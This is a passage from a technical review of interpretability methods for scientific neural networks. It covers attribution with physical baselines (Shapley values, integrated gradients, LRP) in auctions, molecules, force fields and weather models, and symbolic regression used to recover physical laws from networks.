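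The vortex direction also worked in other systems. It strengthened convection in a fluid heated from below and added swirls to a simulation of colliding gases. In a simulated chemical reaction, where there is no fluid to rotate, it turned drifting spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has learned a general representation of rotation. Their results are much more hopeful than Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's findings on the same network, but the two don't contradict each other. The two groups studied different layers, and a direction can work on average even if no single feature keeps a stable role.

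The evidence is mostly pictures, some of them odd. Subtracting the vortex direction should flatten the pressure field, but in one experiment it inverted the field, with highs in place of lows. Averaging the direction over space first gave more sensible results. Fear and colleagues ask whether Walrus simulates a real vortex from a small disturbance or just makes the output look like one, and leave the question open. They also report that flows close to forming vortices needed only a small push, while smooth flows far from forming them needed one so strong that it badly distorted the pressure and velocity. But a shear flow close to instability will roll up after almost any small disturbance. A push of equal size in a random direction would show how much of the effect is due to the vortex direction.

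## Dividing a prediction among its inputs in physical units

Attribution methods divide one prediction among the input variables, and the shares can have the same unit as the output. Because the input variables already have names, a forecaster who asks why AIFS predicts a pressure of 960 hectopascals off Ireland doesn't have to know what any activation inside the model represents. But the forecaster must decide what to compare the 960 with, and the shares can change a great deal with that choice and with the method.

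### Three ways to divide a prediction

If the network were a plain weighted sum,

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b,$$

the division would be easy. Suppose the weight for temperature is −2 hectopascals per kelvin and the air is 3 kelvin warmer than normal. Temperature then contributes −6 hectopascals. In general, the contribution of input $i$ is

$$R_i = w_i\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the baseline, a list of input values to compare today's values with. The weight alone is a sensitivity. It gives the effect of one extra kelvin, whatever today's temperature is.

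The contributions add up to the whole difference in the output:

$$\sum_i R_i = f(x) - f(\tilde{x}).$$

Because of this property, called conservation, each contribution is an amount of pressure or energy. In a real network the slopes change from point to point, so multiplying today's slopes by the distances from the baseline generally gives the wrong total. Three popular methods handle this differently.

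Shapley values come from game theory. One starts with every input at its baseline value, switches the inputs to today's values one after another, and notes how much the output changes each time. The change caused by one input depends on which others have already switched, so its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

$$R_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big].$$

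Here $N$ is the number of inputs, $S$ is a set of $|S|$ inputs that have already switched, and $x_S$ is the input with only those switched. Twenty inputs have about a million such sets, so for larger problems researchers estimate the average from a sample of them.

Integrated gradients need far fewer runs of the network. The method moves all inputs together along a straight line from the baseline to today's values and averages the slope on the way:

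$$R_i = (x_i-\tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\tilde{x} + t\,(x-\tilde{x})\big)\,dt.$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes the prediction back through the network, one layer at a time. Each activation $k$ divides the share $R_k$ it has received among the activations $j$ in the layer below, in proportion to what they contributed to it:

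$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\,R_k, \qquad z_{jk} = a_j\big(w_{jk} + \gamma \max(w_{jk},0)\big).$$

In this formula, $a_j$ is the lower activation, $w_{jk}$ is the weight that connects it to $k$, and $\gamma$ is a setting that gives positive weights extra importance. The method needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, even for a large network. The rule implies a baseline, often an input of all zeros, rather than having the user choose one. Conservation holds exactly if the network has no constant terms such as $b$, or if the rule leaves them out.

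Conservation doesn't prove that a division is right. Anyone can rescale arbitrary numbers until they have the correct total.

### An auction with two bidders

Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) advises against applying them unchanged to regression networks. A classifier's decision boundary, where "cat" turns into "not a cat", is a natural point of comparison. An energy has no such boundary, so the user has to supply the reference value $\tilde{y}$.

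Their example is an auction in which the highest bid sets the price, $y = \max(P_1, P_2)$. The bids are 1,100 and 900. Suppose the seller asks why the price is 1,100 and not zero. If bidder 1 enters first, the price rises by 1,100 and bidder 2 adds nothing. If bidder 2 enters first, the price rises by 900 and bidder 1 adds another 200. The Shapley values are the averages:

$$R_1 = \frac{1100+200}{2} = 650, \qquad R_2 = \frac{0+900}{2} = 450.$$

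But a seller who wouldn't part with the item for less than 1,000 will want to know why the price is 1,100 and not 1,000. One way to answer is to clip the function, so that it counts only the amount above the reference value:

$$g^+(x) = \max\big(0,\ f(x) - 1000\big).$$

Now bidder 1 adds 100 and bidder 2 adds nothing, regardless of who enters first, so the Shapley values are 100 and 0. Both answers are correct, but the seller can't get the second by rescaling the first. Scaling 650 and 450 down to a total of 100 would credit bidder 2 with 41 units for a bid the seller would have refused.

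Clipping works only if the reference value lies between zero and the prediction. The alternative is to choose baseline bids that produce a price of 1,000, but many pairs of bids do. Baseline bids of 1,000 and 0 again give Shapley values of 100 and 0, while bids of 0 and 1,000 give 150 and −50. Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging over several baselines, which makes the result depend less on the choice of baseline but takes more computing.

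A classifier's boundary doesn't determine how much money there is to divide, so explaining a classifier trained to predict whether the price exceeds 1,000 can't replace explaining the predicted price. For example, the functions $P$, $P^2/1000$ and $\tanh(P-1000)+1000$ all cross 1,000 at the same price, but at a price of 1,100 they exceed it by 100, 210 and 1.

The methods can disagree even with the same baseline. On the straight line from zero to the actual bids, bidder 1 is always ahead, so the slope with respect to the other bid is always zero. Integrated gradients therefore assign all 1,100 units to bidder 1, while the Shapley value assigns 650. The two methods agree if the function is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, but they can differ if the inputs interact, as they do in a maximum and in most physical laws.

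### Retraining and restructuring

Applying LRP directly to $f(x) - \tilde{y}$ doesn't explain the difference, because subtracting the constant $\tilde{y}$ changes only the constant term in the last layer. The rule passes back the same shares as before and leaves a remainder unexplained. Letzgus and colleagues propose two solutions.

Retraining produces a copy of the network that predicts $f(x) - \tilde{y}$ for outputs within a chosen range. The constant term in the last layer has to stay fixed, because otherwise the copy could learn the subtraction by changing only that term. The copy may learn new shortcuts from the data or lose ones that the original used.

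Restructuring rewrites the last layers without any training. It lowers all activations in the last hidden layer by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the lowered activations would produce the reference value. It then explains only what lies above that level. The auction can be written as a small network,

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^+ + \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^+ + \tfrac12(x_2-x_1)^+,$$

where the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The activations are 2,000, 200 and 0. Lowering them by 100 gives 1,900, 100 and 0, which corresponds to a price of exactly 1,000. What remains is 100, 100 and 0. The sum of the bids had accounted for 1,000 of the 1,100 units, but it accounts for only half of the 100 units above the reference value. The other half comes from bidder 1's lead. (A further step turns each lowered activation into three ordinary ones, so that LRP can continue to the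 inputs.)

With $\gamma = 2.5$ and constant terms left out, the formulas give the following results:

| Question | Method | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why 1,100 and not 0? | Shapley values | 650 | 450 |
| | Integrated gradients | 1,100 | 0 |
| | LRP | 681 | 419 |
| Why 1,100 and not 1,000? | Shapley values, clipped | 100 | 0 |
| | LRP, rescaled | 62 | 38 |
| | LRP, restructured | 93 | 7 |

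With $\gamma = 0$, LRP gives the same result as integrated gradients, and as $\gamma$ grows, its result approaches the Shapley values.

Letzgus and colleagues tested their methods on five small datasets with 4 to 13 inputs, using clipped Shapley values as the correct answer. They scaled the error so that random shares with the right total would score 1. The errors for restructuring ranged from 0.12 to 0.61 and were on average 22% lower than those for rescaled LRP. Retraining lowered the error by 17%. These modest gains show only that the results moved closer to Shapley values, which are one of several defensible ways to divide a prediction.

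They also applied restructuring to a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. When they explained the prediction for a 96-year-old relative to an age of 10, practically the whole face contributed, but relative to 80, mainly the area around the eyes did. A distant reference value tends to obscure the details because the explanation is dominated by whatever makes the prediction large.

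### Bonds in paracetamol

The same thing happens with molecular energies. Letzgus and colleagues trained SchNet, a network for molecules, to predict the energy needed to separate a molecule into single atoms. GNN-LRP, a version of LRP for such networks, divided this energy among atoms and bonds. Chemists would expect the bonds to get most of it, and double bonds to get more than single ones.

With a reference value of zero, a large part of the prediction went to the atoms, and the different bonds in paracetamol looked almost the same. The researchers then retrained the network with a different reference, the average energy per atom in molecules that have only single bonds, and the double bond and the ring in paracetamol stood out. In a sample of 100 molecules, the contributions of bonds increased from single to double to triple with both networks. The original network had therefore learned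 the order too, but the atoms' large shares hid it.

In another test, they stretched one carbon–oxygen bond by 0.4 ångström. The retrained network's shares changed clearly around that bond, while the original's hardly changed. But the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46, although both had average errors below 0.02 electronvolts on ordinary molecules. Retraining had produced a network that behaves quite differently on a stretched molecule, so the clearer shares explain the retrained network's prediction but not necessarily the original's.

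The published comparison of bond types gives the contributions in arbitrary units, despite the emphasis on physical units. Hattori and colleagues got bond energies from Allegro in electronvolts, which made them easier to check.

Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, extended the approach to sub-ranges of the output. They split the network's strategy into parts that each cover one range of predicted values, and express the user's question as a weighted combination of these parts. In the auction, the Shapley values give 550 of the first 1,000 units to bidder 1 and 450 to bidder 2, and all of the last 100 to bidder 1, which adds up to the original 650 and 450. In his thesis, *XAI for understanding deep neural networks in regression* (2024), Letzgus used attributions with a chosen reference to monitor wind turbines, where an operator has reason to ask about a particular level of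 output.

### Pairs and triplets in learned force fields

In a traditional force field, a chemist can read off how much each pair of particles contributes to the energy, but a network gives only the total. *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions* (Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues, 2025) used GNN-LRP to recover such contributions from coarse-grained models, which represent a water molecule, or one amino acid of a protein, as a single bead.

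These networks exchange information between neighbouring beads in several rounds. GNN-LRP traces the prediction back through the rounds and assigns a share of it to each "walk", a sequence of beads such as A, B, A. The researchers added up the shares of all walks that stay within a pair to get the pair's contribution, and did the same for triplets.

They tried this on water and methane, using two network designs for each. Pairs of beads repelled each other strongly at short distances, as they should. The triplets contributed almost nothing in methane but mattered in water, where the most stabilising ones had angles of about 50 to 60 degrees. The two designs largely agreed. There was also a check that didn't involve LRP: a simple model with pair forces only reproduced the structure of methane but got the angles between water molecules wrong. This is better support for the triplet result than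 its chemical plausibility. (The contributions of pairs also faded with distance, but the network's design forces them to.)

The method also exposed a small defect in one methane model. Some rare triplets were stabilising even though two of their beads were so close that repulsion should dominate. The training data contained very few such cases, and the simulations had looked fine.

Bonneau and colleagues changed one amino acid at a time in a model of the protein NTL9. Replacing a water-repelling amino acid with a water-attracting one weakened its contacts with the neighbouring strands. This result adds nothing new to the known chemistry, since experiments had already shown that the amino acid at this position helps keep the protein folded, but it does confirm it.

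The published version no longer treats the shares as energies. An earlier version, *Peering inside the black box* (2024), compared them to mass flowing through a pipe and interpreted their sums as energy contributions. But the networks use a smooth activation function for which the division is only approximate, so the shares don't add up to the total energy. Anyone who wants shares in kilocalories per mole has to check how closely they match that total for the network they are using.

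Networks that predict the same energies can also divide them differently. *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* (Esders, Schnake and colleagues, 2025) measured the interaction between two atoms by adding up the importance of all walks that pass through both. Among bonded atoms, nitrogen–nitrogen pairs had the strongest interaction in SchNet and the weakest in another network, PaiNN. Chemists have no agreed definition of the interaction strength of two atoms inside a molecule, so nobody can say for certain which network is right.

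Esders and colleagues had more success in identifying bad networks. They trained PaiNN models on a small peptide and ran 30 simulations with each. A one-layer model and a two-layer model had the same typical force error, 0.25 kcal/mol per ångström, but 22 simulations became unstable with the one-layer model and none with the two-layer model. A possible sign of this problem was visible in the attributions, where the one-layer model's interactions stopped weakening beyond about 5 ångström. In a second comparison, they removed the function that makes interactions fade out with distance. The force error stayed practically the same, but the interactions grew stronger again at long range, and the number of unstable simulations rose from 1 to 24.

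Some models were stable despite showing implausible patterns. Forces between distant parts of a molecule usually weaken as a power of the distance, but in the models with two or more layers, including some stable ones, the measured interactions weakened exponentially. Esders and colleagues attribute the exponential decay to the number of walks between two atoms, which falls exponentially with distance, and regard it as a limitation of the network design. Since their measure is a sum over walks, part of the pattern may come from the measure.

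### Test problems with a known answer

An attribution that looks right to an expert may still be wrong about the network. Geoscientists have therefore built benchmarks in which the correct contributions follow from a formula. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes the principle. The researchers invent a function, generate artificial data from it, and train a network on them. They can choose any function, as long as it determines how much each input contributes. The task in that paper is a classification, in which the network decides whether circles or squares cover more of an image. An earlier benchmark, *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021), is for regression and uses a sum of separate functions, one for each input:

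$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_N(x_N).$$

The contribution of input $i$ is then $C_i(x_i)$, relative to its value at the baseline. This answer is unambiguous, and for a sum of this kind, Shapley values and integrated gradients are identical. The benchmark can therefore expose a method that fails on an easy case, but it can't test the hardest part of the problem, which is how to divide an effect that two inputs produce together.

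Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, chose a problem with interactions, the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection with three variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(\rho - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \beta z.$$

They trained a small network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, with an $R^2$ of 0.9999. Because they knew the equations, they calculated the true slope of the output with respect to each input. They then put these slopes into the explanation methods' formulas in place of the network's own. This gave a separate physical answer for plain sensitivities, for methods like LRP that multiply slopes by the input, and for methods like integrated gradients that start from a chosen baseline.

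Nearly all the methods came close to the physical answer for their own type. The sizes of the contributions they calculated had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with that answer, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with the answer for a different type. Much of the disagreement between methods therefore arises because they calculate different things, not because any of them is in error. The one method that did not come close was a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. In a physical system, this hides everything that pushes the output down, though it can make sense when looking for evidence of a cat.

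Higgs and colleagues also found that the explanations matched the physics worst in the calm regions of the system, where the forecasts were best. They suggest that many wrong sets of slopes can still give a good forecast where small errors don't grow. That is plausible, but their score may exaggerate the effect because it compares the overall direction of all the slopes together. Where the system is unstable, a few large slopes dominate, and a network that gets those right will score well even if the rest are poor.

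Nobody has exact equations to check a full weather model against, but physics-based models can calculate sensitivities for comparison. Higgs and colleagues review two such comparisons. In one, the same narrow band of moisture was the main influence on the strength of the storm Xynthia in both a neural network and a physics-based model. In the other, GraphCast's sensitivities to moisture were about ten times too large and lacked the expected pattern upstream. Both comparisons test only sensitivities, and nobody has yet made an equivalent check of Shapley values or LRP in an operational weather model.

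### Baselines, correlated inputs and impossible weather

A badly chosen baseline can make a correct calculation useless. For example, comparing a pressure of 960 hectopascals over Ireland with zero would mostly explain why there is air there. Higgs and colleagues describe a study by Mamalakis and colleagues in which a network estimated the global mean temperature from a map. With a baseline of 0 °C, the method highlighted the tropics and subtropics as the source of the 15.4 °C estimate. With the average for 1850 to 1880 as the baseline, it highlighted the land and the oceans at middle latitudes. With a year only 0.3 °C warmer as the baseline, all contributions were small. Each of these comparisons is reasonable, but a reader who saw one of the resulting maps without its baseline could easily misread it.

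With LRP, the baseline can change without anyone noticing, because the formula stays the same when the inputs are rescaled. If the inputs are in kelvin, zero means absolute zero, and LRP explains the prediction relative to that. If the engineers have rescaled them to a mean of zero, as they do for most variables in AIFS, zero means average weather, and the explanation is relative to average weather instead.

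Even with a good baseline, attribution can mislead when inputs are correlated. Suppose the temperatures $x_1$ and $x_2$ at two neighbouring grid points are always equal in the data. Networks that compute $2x_1$, $2x_2$ or $x_1 + x_2$ will then make identical predictions. Attribution will credit only the first point in the first network, only the second point in the second, and both equally in the third. Each result may describe its network faithfully, but none shows which location matters in the atmosphere. Some researchers remove inputs until no two are strongly correlated. Hunt and Turner, whose work Higgs and colleagues also review, did this for a model of monsoon storms with a limited number of inputs. It is harder to do for a global weather map, where almost every value is correlated with its neighbours.

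Many methods also run the network on inputs that can't occur. To calculate a Shapley value, one might combine today's deep low with the winds of an average day, although such a low can't exist without strong winds around it. Integrated gradients have a similar problem because they usually follow a straight line between two inputs. The midpoint between a map with a storm off Ireland and a map with a storm off Norway is a map with two weak storms. For molecules, a straight line can send one atom through another. Esders and colleagues note that one could follow a physically realistic path instead, but that this path may be unknown or there may be several.

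The network was never trained on such inputs, and its output for them can be badly wrong, as Lee and Dieng's test with two bare protons showed. The contributions still add up to the right total, so checking conservation won't reveal the error. Higgs and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much this error distorts attributions in realistic models of the Earth. LRP runs the network only on the actual input. This avoids impossible weather, but LRP's implied baseline is harder to interpret.

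### The same shares from different laws

Suppose a network has learned that force is mass times acceleration. For a mass of 2 kilograms and an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, it predicts 6 newtons. Relative to a baseline of zero, Shapley values and integrated gradients both attribute 3 newtons to the mass and 3 to the acceleration. Another network might compute

$$F = 1.5\,m + a,$$

which is wrong as physics but also gives 6 newtons here, again with 3 from each input. If the mass doubles, the first network predicts 12 newtons and the second predicts 9. The attribution of the original prediction contains no trace of this difference.

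Attributions for many predictions contain more information than those for a single one. Bonneau and colleagues plotted the contributions of pairs against distance and got a curve that a chemist can recognise. In one of the two networks above, the contribution of a 2-kilogram mass would grow with the acceleration, which would at least show that the inputs interact. In the other, it would stay at 3 newtons. But the curves depend on the baseline and the method, and someone still has to work out which formula would produce them.

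Attribution is also limited to the quantities the network receives. Wind shear, the change of wind with height, can tear a hurricane apart. If the inputs are the winds at separate heights, attribution splits the effect of shear among them, and a meteorologist who didn't already know about shear would have to notice that only the difference between the winds matters. To find such a combination, or the product of mass and acceleration, researchers have to search for a formula that reproduces what the network computes.

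## Turning the network or one of its parts into an equation

Symbolic regression is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The computer searches for the form of the formula as well as its constants, whereas in ordinary regression a researcher chooses the form, such as a straight line. The numbers can be measurements, but if they are a network's outputs or the activations of one neuron, the formula describes what the network computes. Nobody has to name or label the quantity beforehand, so the method could in principle find one that no physicist has defined. So far it has worked on small networks, mostly ones whose parts each do a simple job.

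### Searching through possible formulas

The program represents each formula as a tree. In the tree for $m_1 m_2/r^2$, the division sign is at the top, with the product of the masses on one branch and the squared distance on the other. The user chooses which variables and operations the trees may contain. Many programs use a genetic algorithm, which starts from random trees, keeps the ones that fit best, changes single symbols, swaps branches between trees, and repeats. The search is slow because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. With 15 symbols to choose from, there are about $2 \times 10^{15}$ ways to fill 13 places, although many aren't valid formulas.

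A longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, by following noise if nothing else. The program therefore reports the best formula it has found at each length, and someone has to choose among them. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, took the formula with the highest score

$$-\frac{\Delta \log(\text{error})}{\Delta(\text{complexity})},$$

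where both changes are relative to the next simpler candidate, and complexity is roughly the number of symbols. Suppose two extra symbols reduce the error from 0.10 to 0.01. The score is 1.15. If another two symbols only reduce it to 0.009, their score is 0.05, and the shorter formula wins.

Fitting the parts of a network can be much easier than fitting raw data. Cranmer and colleagues give the example of an output $z$ that depends on 100 groups of five numbers:

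$$z = f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{100} g(x_j)\Big).$$

Suppose the search has to try a billion formulas to find $f$ and a billion to find $g$. On raw data it has to try all $10^{18}$ pairs, because the right $g$ looks useless when combined with the wrong $f$. A network with the same structure learns $f$ and $g$ as two separate pieces through ordinary training, which is fast. The search can then fit each piece separately and needs to try only two billion formulas. However, the researcher has to guess the structure before training.

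### Squeezing the data through a few neurons

One way to get a readable layer is to make it very narrow. Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, built SciNet, a network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses observations, such as the past positions of a pendulum, into a handful of activations. The decoder receives only these activations and a question, such as where the pendulum will be after seven seconds, and produces the answer. In most of the tests, the training error also included a term that favoured statistically independent activations, so that separate quantities tend to end up in separate neurons.

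The number of neurons the network needs is informative in its own right. Iten and colleagues proved that with a smooth decoder, the narrow layer needs at least as many neurons as there are independent quantities that matter for the answers. (Without smoothness, a single neuron could store any number of quantities in its decimal digits.)

They tested SciNet on four simulated systems. For the pendulum, they varied the spring constant and the damping, and gave the network 50 positions and three neurons. One neuron varied almost linearly with the damping, another varied with the spring constant, and the third stayed nearly constant. The predictions were off by less than 2% of the initial swing.

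In the second system, a free particle hits a particle that rotates on the end of a rod. The network sees both particles before the collision but only the free one afterwards, and has to predict where the rotating one goes. With both masses and the length of the rod set to 1, conservation of angular momentum gives

$$\omega' = (\omega - v) + v',$$

where $\omega$ is the rate of rotation, $v$ is the part of the free particle's velocity that runs opposite to the initial motion of the rod's end, and the primes mark values after the collision. The question already supplies $v'$, so the only thing the decoder needs from before the collision is $\omega - v$, the total angular momentum. Iten and colleagues allowed a single neuron, and it stored exactly this quantity. It more or less had to, because no other single number is enough for accurate predictions, apart from invertible functions of the same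 one.

The third test used qubits, the simplest quantum systems. SciNet had to use the results of some measurements to predict the probabilities of the outcomes of others. Adding neurons to the layer reduced the error until there were two for one qubit or six for a pair, the numbers of parameters that quantum theory requires. When the measurements supplied too little information to determine the state, the error stayed high however many neurons there were. This result is probably the most useful of the four for an unfamiliar system, because researchers can count the relevant quantities without recognising any of them.

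The last test gave the network the positions of the Sun and Mars in the sky as seen from Earth. Iten and colleagues allowed the two activations to change only by a constant amount each week, and the network stored combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. They compare this result to Copernicus's. But they simulated circular orbits, so the angles seen from the Sun grew at a constant rate, while those seen from Earth did not because Mars regularly appears to move backwards. Much of the result therefore came from requiring a constant weekly change.

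To find out what the neurons had stored, the researchers plotted them against textbook quantities, which is much like probing. They suggest symbolic regression as the next step for unfamiliar cases. They varied the physical quantities independently in the simulations, but in nature many are correlated. The approach is also limited to systems that a few numbers can describe, and a global weather forecast probably could not pass through a handful of neurons.

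### Finding the force inside a graph network

Cranmer and colleagues used graph networks, whose parts resemble the parts of Newtonian mechanics. For every pair of particles $i$ and $j$, one small neural network, $\phi^e$, computes a list of numbers called a message. The messages to each particle are added up, and a second small network, $\phi^v$, turns the sum into an acceleration:

$$a_i = \phi^v\Big(p_i,\ \sum_{j} \phi^e(p_i, p_j)\Big),$$

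where $p_i$ contains the position, mass and other properties of particle $i$. In Newton's version, the message is a force and $\phi^v$ divides by the mass. Nothing in training tells the network to do it this way, though, and a message may have 100 components when a force has only two or three.

Keeping the messages small can make them match the true forces much more closely. The researchers simulated four or eight particles with various force laws and measured how much of the variation in the main message components the true forces could explain. With 100 unrestricted components, the $R^2$ was below 0.04 for every law. With exactly as many components as a force has, it was 0.95 or higher. A penalty on large messages worked about as well for springs and gravity-like forces but failed for electric charges, where the $R^2$ was below 0.01.

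The restriction works because the network adds the messages. A neuron can normally store a nonlinear function of a quantity, such as $1/r^2$ instead of $r$. But if the messages were the cubes of the forces, their sum would not determine the total force. A message with the right number of components therefore has to be the force itself, up to a rotation or stretching of the axes. The network's structure removes most of the ambiguity that makes probing for a known quantity unreliable.

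Symbolic regression on the messages then recovered many of the laws. For an inverse-square force in three dimensions, the formula for one message component was

$$\frac{m_2}{r^3}\,\big(0.021\,\Delta x - 0.077\,\Delta y\big),$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances along two axes and $m_2$ is the other particle's mass. The cube is correct, because $\Delta x/r$ only gives the direction and leaves $1/r^2$ for the strength. The mixture of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ is the rotation of the axes. The search had some help, since the inputs included the distance and the displacements ready-made. It failed in some cases, especially if the messages weren't compact.

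#### A new formula for dark matter

The same paper has one of the few examples in which nobody knew the answer. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network on 215,854 simulated dark matter halos to predict how dense each halo's region is compared with the average. The messages turned out to have only one informative component. The search produced

$$\hat\delta_i = a + \frac{S_i}{b + c\,M_i}, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{M_j + k}{p + (q\,d_{ij})^{s}},$$

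where $M$ is a halo's mass, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between halos $i$ and $j$, and $a$, $b$, $c$, $k$, $p$, $q$ and $s$ are fitted constants. So each neighbour contributes according to its mass, and distant neighbours contribute less. The average error was 0.088, against 0.121 for a simpler formula that the researchers had designed by hand.

Cranmer and colleagues then repeated the procedure without the densest fifth of the halos and got the same formula with different constants. On the halos used for training, the network's error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the dense halos that had been left out, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's only to 0.089. They present this as an advantage of short formulas, and it is one for an astronomer who wants a better model of dark matter. But the gap between the two errors means that the formula's predictions for the dense halos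 must differ from the network's by at least 0.05 on average, so the formula describes the network poorly there.

#### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the actual solar system. They used the positions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in total, every half hour for 30 years. The network didn't receive the masses. Each body had one adjustable number in their place, which the program trained together with the rest of the network. The researchers then fitted formulas to the learned force at 500 data points. Of more than a hundred million formulas that the search tried, the one with the best score was

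$$\vec F = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r,$$

which is Newton's law of gravity. When they put this formula into the network in place of the learned force and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from about 9% to 1.6%. The orbits also became more accurate than the original network's. Masses were hardest to determine for bodies that barely affect any others, such as small moons. That is to be expected, because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity.

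Lemos and colleagues are open about how much they built in. The network divides the total force by the adjustable mass, as Newton's second law requires, and makes the forces between two bodies equal and opposite, as his third law requires. They also rotated the data at random during training so that no direction was special. Another choice probably helped a great deal. The network received distances and masses as logarithms, and it produced the strength of the force in logarithmic form as well. In logarithms, Newton's law is a plain weighted sum:

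$$\log F = \log G + \log M_1 + \log M_2 - 2\log r.$$

Few functions would be easier for a network to learn than this one. The orbits come from NASA's HORIZONS system, which calculates them by fitting a gravitational model to observations. The data are realistic, but they were calculated using the theory that the network was supposed to rediscover.

### Comparing gradients

Most networks have no component that must equal a force. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, proposed a method for any single neuron in any network. A neuron may hold a quantity $g$ only in a disguised form, $f = \phi(g)$, where $\phi$ is unknown but invertible. By the chain rule,

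$$\nabla f = \phi'(g)\,\nabla g.$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how fast the neuron's value changes with each input. The unknown function only multiplies the gradient of $g$ by a number, so the two gradients always lie along the same line.

Take a neuron that stores $1/r^2$, where $r = \sqrt{x^2+y^2}$ and the network's inputs are the displacements $x$ and $y$. The gradients are

$$\nabla r = \frac{(x,\,y)}{r}, \qquad \nabla\frac{1}{r^2} = -\frac{2\,(x,\,y)}{r^4}.$$

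At the point (3, 4), the gradient of $r$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of $1/r^2$ is (−0.0096, −0.0128). Scaled to length 1, the second becomes (−0.6, −0.8), which is exactly opposite to the first because $1/r^2$ falls as $r$ grows. The scaled gradient of a wrong candidate such as $x + y$ is (0.71, 0.71), which isn't on the same line as the other two. The gradients of $r$ and $1/r^2$ lie on the same line at every point, so unlike the $R^2$ of a linear probe, this match doesn't depend on the range of distances in the data.

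The search therefore looks for a formula $T$ whose scaled gradients are as close as possible to the neuron's, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert \frac{\nabla T(x_i)}{\lVert\nabla T(x_i)\rVert} - \frac{\nabla f(x_i)}{\lVert\nabla f(x_i)\rVert}\right\rVert^2.$$

This measure treats opposite directions as a mismatch, so $-r$ and $1/r$ would match the $1/r^2$ neuron but $r$ would not. The mismatch makes no practical difference, since all these functions carry the same information. For the same reason, gradients can't show whether the neuron represents a distance, a potential energy or a force. Recovering the exact form requires plotting the neuron's value against $r$ and fitting a curve, which is easy with one variable. If the network's only input is $r$, every gradient lies along the same line and the comparison is useless.

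Wetzel also gives a proof of the converse, that functions with parallel gradients everywhere must be invertible functions of each other. The proof assumes that the ratio of the two gradients depends only on the value of $g$, which isn't always true. Let $g = x^2$, and let $f$ be $x^2$ for positive $x$ and $x^4$ for negative $x$. Their gradients point the same way everywhere, but $f$ has different values at 0.5 and −0.5 even though $g$ has the same value at both, so $f$ is not a function of $g$. Parallel gradients are reliable evidence of an invertible relationship only where all the points with the same value of $g$ are connected.

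#### What the gradients recovered

Wetzel first tried the method on six networks that sort points into two classes according to a known formula. By his count, it found the exact form for four of them and a good approximation for the other two. An ordinary symbolic search on the class labels found only three. For one of the two approximations, the true rule was $p/q > 1$, where $p$ is the product $x_1x_2$ and $q$ is the sum of squares $(x_3-x_4)^2+(x_5-x_6)^2$. The method returned the difference $p - q$. Multiplying both sides of the rule by $q$, which is never negative, shows that this difference is positive in exactly the same cases. Both formulas therefore give the same labels, so the network may compute the difference and the method may have described it correctly, although Wetzel describes the result as a failure to learn the division.

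A seventh network shows why a formula fitted to data doesn't necessarily explain a network trained on the same data. In one class, $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ were both above 1, and in the other they were both below 1, so either product was enough to separate the classes. The search on the labels returned $x_1x_2$, but the gradients showed that the network used $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$.

In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, Patel and Wetzel extended this to hidden neurons that never had a target value. They trained a network to judge, for instance, whether two snapshots of a moving particle come from the same trajectory. The network has to compress each snapshot into one number, and a good choice is something that stays constant along a trajectory, such as the energy. They ran 12 experiments on moving particles, matrices, electromagnetic fields and spacetime,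 including these:

| Data | Known constant quantity | Formula found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 matrices with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, under a change of axes | $a+d$ | $(a+d)/(-0.878)$ |
| The same, with the first quantity held fixed | $ad-bc$ | $bc-ad$ |
| Particle on a spring | $\tfrac12v^2+\tfrac12x^2$ | $v^2+x^2$ |
| Particle on a stiffening spring | $\tfrac12v^2+\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac14x^4$ | $v^2+x^2+0.513\,x^4$ |
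| Particle circling a centre | $x_1v_2-x_2v_1$ | $x_2v_1-x_1v_2$ |
| Events in spacetime | $t^2-x_1^2-x_2^2-x_3^2$ | $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2-t^2$ |

Differences in sign or by a constant factor don't matter. In most of the experiments, the neuron stored the quantity in a visibly curved form. In the experiment in the second row, once the researchers had found one constant quantity, they gave all the training examples the same value of it, which forced the network to rely on another.

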